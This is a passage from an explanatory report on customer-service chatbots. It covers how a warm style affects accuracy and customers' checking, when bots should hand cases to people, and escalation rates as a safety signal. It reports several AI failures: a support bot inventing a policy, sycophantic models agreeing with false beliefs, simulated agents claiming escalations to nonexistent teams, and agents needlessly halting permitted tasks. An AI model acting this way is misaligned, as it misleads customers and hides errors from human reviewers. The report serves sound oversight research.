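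The chatbot's escalation rate would have been little help in finding the error, because Moffatt had received a welcome answer and had no reason to ask the chatbot for a person. Moffatt later wrote to the airline repeatedly, but nothing at the airline connected a refund dispute in one department to a chatbot's answer in another.

### "Sam" at Cursor

In 2025, some customers of Cursor, an AI program for writing code, emailed the company because the program logged them out when they switched between computers. According to Fortune, a reply from "Sam", an AI system, called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. eWeek reports that the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

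A user posted on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, about the logouts and the reply. The story spread and some customers cancelled. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces a report from The Register, quotes Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor. He wrote "We have no such policy", apologised, and explained that AI-assisted replies were the "first filter" for support emails. The company refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labelling the AI's replies. The logouts came from a software fault that affected slow connections.

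Unlike the boots customer, these people had noticed a problem and reported it. But the chatbot handled the reports itself and said the problem was a deliberate policy. It had invented that policy, and the false explanation helped to hide a second error, a fault in the software. Customers who believed the explanation had no reason to write again, except perhaps to complain about the policy.

The human name may have made this worse. A customer who thinks an employee has already considered her case has less reason to ask for one. *Cursor's Masterful AI Customer Service*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes other automated emails from the company that read "as if someone were reviewing my file". The customer had paid an overdue bill, but the account was still restricted ten days later. This is one customer's report, and the Cursor case can't show whether people would have doubted the policy sooner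 if the email had carried no name. But it does suggest that a humanlike style could reduce requests for a person because customers mistake the chatbot for an employee, even if they feel no warmer towards it.

The company had recently changed how Cursor managed login sessions, so an increase in emails about logouts would have pointed to a fault, however confidently Sam explained them. To notice the increase, staff would have had to count support emails by topic, including those the AI had already answered. They could also have searched the AI's replies for statements about company policy and checked them against the real policies, which would have immediately shown that the one-device rule was not a real policy.

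Customers' posts can also reveal an invented rule. In another thread on the company's forum, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a customer objects that "this policy seems unnecessarily restrictive". An employee who knew that no such policy existed could have told from that sentence that customers were getting wrong information from somewhere.

Cursor's users could compare answers because many of them had the same problem at about the same time, and they were programmers who already discussed software in public. Most customers have nobody to compare answers with when a chatbot wrongly refuses them a refund.

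## Does a warm style make errors more common or harder to notice?

A humanlike style could increase a chatbot's unreported errors if it leads the chatbot to make more mistakes or customers to notice fewer of them. Suppose a plain chatbot makes 400 errors a month and customers report 20% of them, so employees hear about 80. A warmer version makes 500 errors and customers report 16%. Employees still hear about 80, but unreported errors have risen from 320 to 420.

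Researchers have studied the two effects separately and almost entirely outside customer service. Most tested warmth (a friendly, caring manner) rather than names or avatars.

### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, examined whether warmth makes a language model less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with users, making the replies more empathetic and informal but keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the rewritten conversations. The models ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o itself.

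The original and warm versions answered 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories. Error rates for the original models ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm versions did worse on every set, by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, the average increase was 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points. These presumably come from particular models and kinds of message, since none of the four averages reaches 10.)

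The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example in a summary with the same title. Most models reject the myth that coughing prevents heart attacks, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes bring relief.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added to the questions a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the chatbot or stated a mistaken belief.

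| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm versions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger did not significantly change the gap. This is mildly reassuring for companies because their customers are probably annoyed more often than sad. However, some customers, such as those asking about a bereavement fare, may well be grieving.

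Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It could matter in customer service because customers often say how they understand a rule. If the boots customer had written "I suppose I've missed the 30 days", a chatbot inclined to agree would have confirmed her mistake. Other customers are wrong in their own favour, and a chatbot that agrees with them makes a promise the company may not keep.

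### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned the three largest models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. The cold versions consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. However, the cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, and learning to be direct might by itself make a model more accurate.

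The shorter length of warm replies explains very little of the increase in errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies were more often wrong, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The researchers also instructed the same three models to be warm, without further training. Accuracy often fell, but less sharply and less consistently than after fine-tuning. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, came when users stated false beliefs. Many companies probably set a chatbot's manner with instructions, since writing them is much cheaper than retraining a model.

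Standard tests showed little of this loss of accuracy. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, which tests broad knowledge, and GSM8K, which tests mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The absence of sad users and mistaken beliefs from standard tests can explain at most part of this, because the warm models also did worse on plain questions. Ibrahim and colleagues think warmth training changes the balance between accuracy and other aims in open-ended conversation, but they don't know which kinds of task reveal the change. A company that ran only a general test before and after changing its chatbot's personality could therefore miss a loss of accuracy.

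### A second team blames the training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the loss comes from the training data, not from warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues trained both their warm and cold models on rewritten replies, so they had no model trained on the originals. Shi and colleagues added that comparison by fine-tuning three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites, using a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source. They also trained the models on warm answers to questions that resembled those in the tests.

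| Questions | Unaltered replies | Warm replies | Warm answers to test-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −7 | −6 | −1 |
| Trivia | −7 | −7 | −1 |
| Medicine | −5 | −5 | 0 |

(Changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged across the three models.)

The models lost about as much accuracy when the tone of the training conversations was left unchanged. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to a mismatch between the training conversations, which were long chats, and the tests, which were mostly single questions. When the training questions resembled the tests, the loss nearly disappeared.

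Warmth still seemed to affect honesty. All three models trained on warm answers to test-like questions scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Versions trained to be warm about emotional problems and direct or professional about other subjects scored 7 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm ones. So warmth training might leave a model's knowledge intact but make the model more likely to contradict it under pressure.

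The two papers' findings are easier to reconcile than a reader might expect from their titles. The cold versions were large models, while Shi and colleagues trained only models with 7–8 billion parameters, which may be easier to damage. They also used about ten times as many conversations as the other team. The most direct way to settle the question would be to train a large model on unaltered replies, which neither team did.

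Experiments that use instructions to make a model warmer avoid this dispute because they involve no retraining. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same kind of warm instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Telling it to be warm about feelings but direct about facts produced the best trivia score of any instructions they tried. With a small Llama model, the uniformly warm instructions raised accuracy in mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6% but lowered it in medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7%. Asking for warmth can evidently change accuracy a lot, but whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the model and the task.

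Shi and colleagues also found weaker evidence that users' emotional remarks reduce accuracy more in warm models than in the originals. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to trivia questions, accuracy fell by 4 points in both original models, and by 5 points and 1 point in the warm versions.

The effect of agreeableness on sycophancy also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 models. Agreeableness made a clear difference in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B but much less in GPT-OSS 20B, and for some models a persona reduced sycophancy compared with a generic instruction. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training that made four models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss on MMLU. A company therefore can't tell from these studies whether a warmer style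 would make its own chatbot worse.

### From trivia to a returns policy

Questions about trivia and medicine mostly test what a model learned in training. Many service chatbots instead look up answers in the company's policies and customer records (retrieval-augmented generation). A warm manner is unlikely to make a chatbot misstate a delivery date it has just retrieved, so the increase of 7.43 points does not estimate the effect in customer service, which may well be smaller.

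A chatbot that looks things up can still make errors, though, because it has to find the right rule, notice any exceptions and apply them to the customer's case. The boots refusal was an error of this kind, since the shop's policy included the extended returns period. The results on false beliefs probably apply to customer service better than those on trivia, because a chatbot has to contradict a customer who wrongly insists that a fee doesn't apply to her, even if it can look up the correct answer.

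Ibrahim and colleagues are uncertain how large the effect is in deployed systems. Companies may use more sophisticated training than theirs, and messages that combine feelings, personal details and a factual question may be rare. The models in both papers are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of language models' habits of speech, recommends that anyone changing a model's persona also test its factual accuracy in the area where it will work. A shop could put a few hundred old customer questions with known answers to a plain and a warm version of its chatbot, adding a mistaken claim to some of the questions. The shop could then see whether warmth increases errors before any customer uses the new version, but the test wouldn't show whether customers would notice those errors.

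### Do people accept more wrong answers from a friendly chatbot?

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to answering this question. It gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

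People with the warm chatbot were more likely to choose its wrong answers than people with the neutral one, with about twice the odds (p = 0.030). Someone with an even chance of choosing a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a two in three chance with the warm one.

Warmth may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, rather than specifically worse at spotting its errors. The effect on agreement was nearly as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, though the effect for right answers fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). When the chatbot was wrong, warmth also did not significantly reduce the share of participants who found the right answer (p = 0.347), perhaps because many who rejected the chatbot's suggestion chose another wrong option.

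Warmth also didn't significantly change whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Personal habit mattered far more, as 82 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth has its effect later, by making people more likely to believe the chatbot when sources conflict. They call this influence subconscious because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of those disliked the tone.

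This evidence is only suggestive. Only one of several tests of warmth was significant, and it adjusts for ratings that participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answer. The chatbot's tone could have influenced those ratings. However, participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, so a bigger difference in style may have a larger effect than the experiment found.

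Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found the opposite with a polite chatbot. In their experiment, 120 students took a 30-question quiz with help from a simulated chatbot that gave nine wrong answers. Its tone was either neutral or polite, with phrases such as "With respect". Students chose the chatbot's wrong answer on 25% of all questions when it was neutral and on 20% when it was polite, which is about five in six of its wrong answers and two in three, respectively.

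Trust in the two versions did not differ significantly, but students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding. Pak and colleagues think the polite wording may have made them pay closer attention. Some of the wording was also odd, which might make readers suspicious. In the paper's example, the polite version of a false answer about the architect of Hearst Castle ends by suggesting that the matter "warrants polite further inquiry". The quiz also gave students feedback that most customers don't get. It showed them after each question whether they had answered correctly, so those who followed the chatbot could soon discover that it made mistakes.

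The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because stiff courtesy and cheerful enthusiasm are different cues. But neither put participants in the position of a customer with money to lose.

The effect of first-person speech is harder to assess. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), a search assistant expressed doubt about its answers to medical questions either in the first person or impersonally. According to Yazan and colleagues, people with access to the assistant checked other sources less than people without it and were less accurate overall. Because both wordings expressed doubt, the experiment didn't test how the word "I" affects people who read a confident wrong answer.

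### Sounding competent

A chatbot may discourage checking by seeming capable, whether or not it seems human. According to *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, there is limited direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more open to changing their beliefs. The paper cites a study in which changes in people's beliefs on general-knowledge questions tracked how intelligent they thought the chatbot was more closely than how conscious they thought it was.

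Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions. A chatbot's warmth and its apparent understanding of people's feelings predicted both how much people trusted it and how useful they found it. Seeming to share those feelings mainly predicted how close people felt to it. Acknowledging a customer's disappointment might therefore make a chatbot more credible than claiming to be disappointed too. These findings are about perceptions, though, and people who trust a chatbot may still notice its mistakes.

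University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* describes a study in which 254 people had 551 conversations with chatbots. Many of the participants asked trick questions, but their trust rose whether or not they found a problem. The researchers think a professional tone, fast replies and source citations contributed, though they did not randomly vary the style. If they are right, replacing a chatbot's name and jokes with formal answers won't necessarily make customers more careful.

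*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people treat errors by AI systems, especially systems that organisations provide. In that research, source citations and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its advice. Citations do not always prevent reliance on wrong answers, though, since Moffatt relied on Air Canada's answer even though it included a link.

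Blanchard and colleagues also found that few studies involve real customers, and that most research records only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted or checked it. This matters because a customer who doubts a refusal but doesn't bother to argue needs an easier way to reach a person, while one who never doubted it needs a reason to reconsider it. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring doubt or checking. In one experiment on choosing a car, people who used an AI search tool were happier with the experience even when they made worse decisions.

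### When users approved of a faulty model

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows how approval can hide a fault from the developer as well as from users. The company finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was so agreeable that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

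OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. This training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of response that score well. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release then missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In its first statement, OpenAI admitted having "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted by the AI blogger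 Willison, 2025).

User feedback also helped expose the fault. After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them could recognise flattery. A shop has far fewer customers, and a wrong refusal is much harder to notice than excessive praise.

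The update changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. For customer service, it suggests that a company that keeps whichever chatbot version gets the best ratings may end up with the one that agrees with customers most. The boots customer, for example, might well have given Sam a thumbs-up.

### How much of the chain has evidence?

No study seems to have tested whether a warmer style leads to errors that customers miss and no employee reviews. Experiments have shown that warmth can make some models less accurate, but how much of the loss comes from warmth is in dispute. Applying that result to a chatbot that works from company records is also an inference. The evidence on whether warmth makes errors harder to notice comes from a few small experiments with conflicting results, none of them with real customers.

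That customers won't complain about errors they don't notice is also an inference, but a fairly safe one. A customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to dispute it, and ChatGPT users don't mention most of its failures. When customers don't complain, human review depends on the company's own checks, such as random audits.

The less certain steps could work in the opposite direction. If courteous wording makes customers read more carefully, or if a chatbot responds warmly to feelings but states facts directly, fewer errors might go unnoticed than with a plain chatbot.

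## Can the chatbot itself recognise when a person should step in?

A chatbot can transfer a case to an employee even if the customer never objects. *Time to Transfer* (2020) describes the task as monitoring a conversation, predicting when the chatbot will fail and handing over to a human agent in time. Companies can set the chatbot to hand over when it receives certain kinds of request, when a customer seems frustrated, or when an answer is likely to be wrong.

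### When a transfer is worth the cost

Transferring a customer to a person is worthwhile if the chatbot's probability of error, multiplied by the cost of an error, is greater than the cost of the person's time. Suppose an error costs $50 and the person's time costs $5. If the chatbot has a 4% chance of being wrong, answering costs $2 on average, so it should answer. At 20%, answering costs $10 on average, so it should transfer the customer. The threshold is 10%, where the two options cost the same.

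*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimises cost for a model that estimates its own accuracy correctly. The paper expresses the threshold as the confidence a model needs before it acts, which is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a person's time to the cost of an error, or 90% here. The telecom chatbot Lisa used this kind of threshold, passing a message to an employee when its software's confidence that it had understood the message was 95% or lower. That level would be right if a wrong reply cost 20 times as much as an employee's time.

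An overconfident chatbot transfers too few cases. If it underestimates its chance of error by 8 percentage points, it transfers a case only when the true chance is above 18%. It therefore keeps cases with a 15% chance of error, and in 100 of them it makes about 15 errors costing $750, whereas employees would have cost $500. Underconfidence also wastes money. If the chatbot overestimates its chance of error by 8 points, it transfers cases with a 4% chance of error, and the company spends $500 per 100 cases to avoid errors worth $200. The company can see the cost of unnecessary transfers in its wage bill, but customers may never report the extra errors.

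The threshold also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a shop $50 only if the customer complains, and one in five customers does. A wrong refusal then costs the shop $10 on average, and the threshold rises to 50%. If a friendlier style halved the share who complain, the average cost would fall to $5 and the shop would never gain from a transfer. To protect customers who don't complain, the shop has to count their losses too.

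The rule also assumes that the employee gets the case right. If employees correct only half of the errors that reach them, the threshold in the original example doubles to 20%.

### How eight models decided when to defer

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this choice on two models from each of four families. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The four main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. None involved customer service. The models usually received a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

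Every model escalated fewer cases as the accuracy given in the hint rose, but the accuracy at which a model escalated half of its cases varied widely. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 56% and 81% for the two Qwen models. If an error cost $50 and a person's time cost $5, GPT-5-nano's threshold would be almost ideal. GPT-5-mini would usually act even with a 40% chance of error, losing an average of $20 to save $5.

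The models had no information about costs in this part of the experiment, so neither threshold was wrong. But a company that switched models could change its transfer rate a great deal without meaning to.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and inferred each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average inferred confidence (80%) was close to its accuracy (78%), but its confidence was as much as 38 points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments. A chatbot could similarly transfer too many delivery questions and too few refund disputes while its overall transfer rate looked reasonable.

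The researchers then tried to improve the decisions, using a rule in which an error cost four times as much as escalating.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before the answer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

(Share of decisions that matched the cheapest choice.)

Further training worked best. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, the Qwen model made almost perfect decisions, even on the film task, which it had not been trained on. But the hint gave it the accuracy figure, so it only had to do the arithmetic. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually 75–85%, and only about 84% of its decisions were right. A service chatbot has such a hint only if the company supplies one, such as the error rate that random audits have found for refund questions.

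### Are newer models better at this?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates noticeably better than earlier models' did.

To decide which chats to transfer, a company also needs the chatbot's confidence to be lower in the chats that go wrong. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every chat is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone choose between chats. Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence ratings had generally become better at separating failures from successes in simulated customer service, but not in a test of general research tasks. The customer-service test had only 26 tasks, all about airlines, so the improvement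 may not extend to other services.

Models can also fail at a task they have completed before. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on service tasks with simulated customers who were annoyed, anxious or otherwise emotional. The best model succeeded in 78.6% of attempts but completed only 66.5% of the tasks in all three attempts. A single successful test is therefore not enough for a company to rule out transfers to a person for that type of request.

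Even a good confidence check would miss some errors. If the chatbot that refused the boots refund never retrieved the extended returns policy, nothing would make its answer look doubtful, so the software would report high confidence and would not transfer the customer to a person.

### A bank's chatbot for customers in distress

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot at the British bank NatWest for people reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. The chatbot asks questions and sorts cases so they reach the right team. A separate language model checks whether to end the chat and send the customer elsewhere, such as to a specialist phone line. Reasons for doing so include the customer asking to stop or showing signs of vulnerability.

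In tests, more than 90% of these transfers were necessary (precision), and the software made more than 90% of the necessary transfers (recall). The tests used set trigger phrases, so they show only that the software recognises those phrases. A frightened customer who answers every question briefly and calmly may not use any of them.

Precision can also drop in live use if fewer customers need a transfer than in the test. Suppose half of 1,000 test chats need one, and the software has 90% precision and recall. It makes 450 correct transfers and 50 unnecessary ones, so it wrongly transfers 10% of the customers who don't need one. If only 50 of 1,000 live chats need a transfer, the same software makes 45 correct transfers and 95 unnecessary ones, and precision falls to 32%.

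Atreya and colleagues describe the chatbot as deployed, but they tested it in simulations and with staff, not with live customers. In the main test, language models imitated customers in about 3,000 cases based on old phone transcripts. With GPT-5, the chatbot sorted cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's specialists played the customers, the improvement was 16.0%. The two tests may have used different models, but the gap is a reason not to assume that real customers would see the larger improvement.

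The team also had GPT-4.1 grade conversations with yes-or-no answers. It agreed with human graders on 79–92% of objective judgements (76–92% in the paper's conclusion), such as whether the chatbot had its facts right. It agreed with them only about 60% of the time on empathy and the potential for frustration. Random answers would agree about half the time, so automated grades are weak evidence of whether a chat would upset a customer.

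### Detecting frustration in real conversations

Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, got better results with 555 real conversations from an automated booking and reception system. The company's existing software looked for swear words, insults and other negative terms. It never wrongly flagged a conversation, but it detected only 1% of those in which human annotators saw frustration. Customers mostly showed frustration by repeating themselves, in messages about three words long.

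When GPT-4o read the whole conversation, it caught 96% of the frustrated customers, and 74% of its alarms were correct. Adding two examples to its instructions lowered the share of frustrated customers it caught to 66% but raised the share of correct alarms to 92%. A small change to the instructions can therefore change how many customers reach a person. The human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so some of GPT-4o's apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion.

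Even a perfect frustration detector would miss the boots customer, who was content with a wrong answer. It may also act too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that human help at Alibaba did much less good once frustration had built up.

### Fixed rules and a record of the conversation

A keyword is also a poor trigger because it can misread what the customer needs. A customer who writes "your agent told me to restart the router" isn't asking for an agent, and one who has explained the same problem three times may need a person without ever writing "agent".

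Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer-service chatbot in live use that takes account of the whole conversation. Its language model can propose a transfer to a person, but ordinary program code decides, using fixed rules. The code records the chatbot's requests for clarification and the customer's requests for a person. It resets this record when the topic changes, so that problems with one topic don't affect the next.

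Because the rules are fixed, the company can inspect them and apply them the same way to every customer. But fixed rules can also delay a transfer. If they required two requests for a person, a customer who asked once and gave up would never reach one. Wu and colleagues don't publish their thresholds.

Their system also makes human review more likely after a transfer. The employee sees the chatbot's attempted answer next to the help articles and rules it used, and can mark which article was correct or where the chatbot went wrong. An employee who saw the returns rules beside the boots refusal would be more likely to notice the mistake than one who saw only a summary.

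In a review after launch, 89.5% of the new system's sessions were accurate, compared with 79.0% of the old system's. But Wu and colleagues had not yet fully checked whether the chatbot chose correctly between answering, asking a question and transferring, so these figures don't show how reliable its transfers are.

Even a simple rule for escalation can be hard to apply. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested how well software could judge, after the fact, whether a chatbot had followed one such rule. The chatbot had to escalate when a customer raised the same unresolved issue at least three times, counting rephrased requests but not messages that added new information. A small language model was right 56% of the time when it received the rule as a plain instruction, and 82% of the time when a program broke the rule into narrow questions and combined the answers. GPT-5.5, a much stronger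 model, reached 89% without this help.

Chatbots can also transfer customers unnecessarily. In the simulated service tasks of *LedgerAgent* (2026), AI agents often stopped or handed the customer over to a person when they met a complication, such as a limit on payment methods, even though the rules allowed them to finish the task. Unnecessary transfers leave employees less time for customers who need their help.

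### Complaints without a person to turn to

Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, simulated language models handling complaints by themselves. They built 2,500 scenarios from public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery companies. GPT-5 played the customer and revealed details gradually, while seven models, including GPT-5, each played the service agent. GPT-5 also scored the chats out of 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and whether the outcome was fair.

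The two best agents, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged about 3.6. A common weakness was offering money before learning what had happened. Qwen3-32B offered a goodwill payment in its first reply in 92% of chats, when the customer had revealed only about 19% of the relevant details. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made its first offer within two replies in 79% of chats.

Early payments could end complaints too soon and keep errors from being reviewed. In one example, a hotel guest had to change rooms at 1 a.m. because the shower wouldn't turn off, and asked what had gone wrong. The agent refunded $169 and added a $100 credit without explaining anything. The guest thanked it, and the chat ended.

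In another example, a wheelchair user complained about a driver who had refused to help, and the agent replied that it had "formally escalated this" to two internal teams, neither of which existed in the simulation. The agent's instructions allowed it to promise a later review but gave it no way to transfer the customer to a person. A real customer who read that message might see no need to ask for a person, so a company should check that cases its chatbot claims to have escalated reached somebody.

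The agents also often failed to take the initiative with passive customers and conceded too much to aggressive ones. A company that relied on the agents would probably learn least about the problems of passive customers.

Ng and colleagues didn't compare the models with human agents, so the scores don't show that people would have done better. The weaknesses also seem fixable. Giving GPT-5 written procedures raised its average score from 3.45 to 3.92 in one test. Further training raised a small Qwen model's score from 2.95 to 3.58 and cut its average goodwill offer from $86 to $45.

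### Does tone affect the chatbot's own transfers?

No study seems to have tested whether a chatbot's tone affects when it transfers customers to a person. Ibrahim and colleagues measured whether warm models answered correctly, but not whether they handed cases over.

The closest evidence is on software that analyses conversations afterwards. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found that a chatbot's own apologies could cause simple emotion detectors to make errors, because phrases such as "I'm sorry" dominated the transcript's emotional tone. One detector labelled most conversations negative when given both sides, and only 34% of its alarms were correct. If transfers to a person depended on such a detector, a more apologetic chatbot could cause more of them even if its customers were no unhappier. The large language models were less prone to this error.

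A warm tone could also reduce transfers. If it made customers' messages calmer, software that reacts to frustration would detect less of it. A warm model that tends to agree with customers might also grant a doubtful request that it should have passed to an employee. Tone would probably have less effect on fixed rules that transfer a customer after a set number of failed attempts.

A company could test part of this without involving customers. It could rewrite only the chatbot's messages in several hundred recorded chats, once in a plain style and once in a warm one, and run the transfer software on both versions. Any consistent difference in transfers would come from the chatbot's wording. The company would need a live trial to find out whether that wording also changes what customers write back.

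## How can escalation rates be monitored as a safety signal?

Most companies already count how often customers ask for a person or complain. This count depends not only on how many errors the chatbot makes, but also on whether customers notice an error, speak up and get through to someone. A humanlike style could affect at least whether they notice and whether they speak up. Because the count costs little to collect and is available every day, a manager could easily treat it as a measure of errors alone.

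### What goes into the rate

The customer-driven escalation rate, R, is the share of conversations that customers escalate through a requested transfer, a formal complaint or an appeal. It leaves out bot-initiated transfers. It has five components:

R = e · n · v · a + f

- **e** is the share of conversations that contain an error.
- **n** is the chance that the customer notices the error.
- **v** is the chance that a customer who has noticed it speaks up.
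- **a** is the chance that the request or complaint gets through to a person.
- **f** is the share of conversations that customers escalate although the chatbot made no error, for example because they prefer talking to people.

The table applies the formula to an invented company with 10,000 conversations a month, where everyone who asks for a person gets one (a = 1). It assumes that the warm version of the chatbot makes more errors, which some experiments support and others contradict, and that customers notice and report a smaller share of those errors.

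| | Plain chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an error | 500 | 700 |
| Customers who notice the error | 50% = 250 | 40% = 280 |
| Customers who notice and speak up | 40% of 250 = 100 | 30% of 280 = 84 |
| Escalations without an error | 200 | 120 |
| All escalations | 300 (R = 3%) | 204 (R = 2.04%) |
| Errors that nobody reviews | 400 | 616 |

The warm chatbot has about a third fewer escalations but over 50% more unreviewed errors. In practice, even more errors would go unreviewed, because employees don't always check the chatbot's answer when they take over a case. Only 12% of the warm chatbot's errors reach a person. This figure is invented, but it matches the share of ChatGPT failures that Potts and Sudhof classed as visible.

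A company can't calculate the number of errors from R alone. Solving the formula for e gives (R − f) / (n · v · a), so the company would also need to know f, n, v and a. Suppose a third chatbot makes only 250 errors. If customers notice half of them and report 40% of those, 50 errors reach a person. Another 154 escalations don't involve an error, so the total is 204. This chatbot has the same escalation rate as the warm one, but it leaves 200 errors unreviewed instead of 616.

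Reading every escalated case would help a little, because the company could separate the 84 escalations about real errors from the other 120. It still wouldn't know whether those 84 were all the errors or one in eight of them.

### A live test in which requests didn't follow errors

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that report both errors and requests for a person. The researchers' company, T-Tech, randomly assigned customers with questions about its referral programme to a new AI agent or an older chatbot that followed fixed scenarios. The test ran for eight days, and each version handled more than 17,500 conversations.

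Trained assessors then reviewed a random sample of 747 interactions without knowing which version had produced them. They found at least one error in 25.9% of the old chatbot's interactions and 9.3% of the new agent's. Yet customers asked for a person in 11.8% of the old chatbot's conversations and 11.7% of the new agent's. If customers had reported a fifth of errors with each version, and nothing else had changed, requests would have fallen by about 3.3 percentage points.

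This may be partly because the old chatbot transferred more customers without being asked. The share of conversations that ended without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, so some customers whom the old chatbot would have transferred automatically may now have had to ask. Many of the old chatbot's errors were also actions unrelated to what the customer needed, and customers may have tolerated these.

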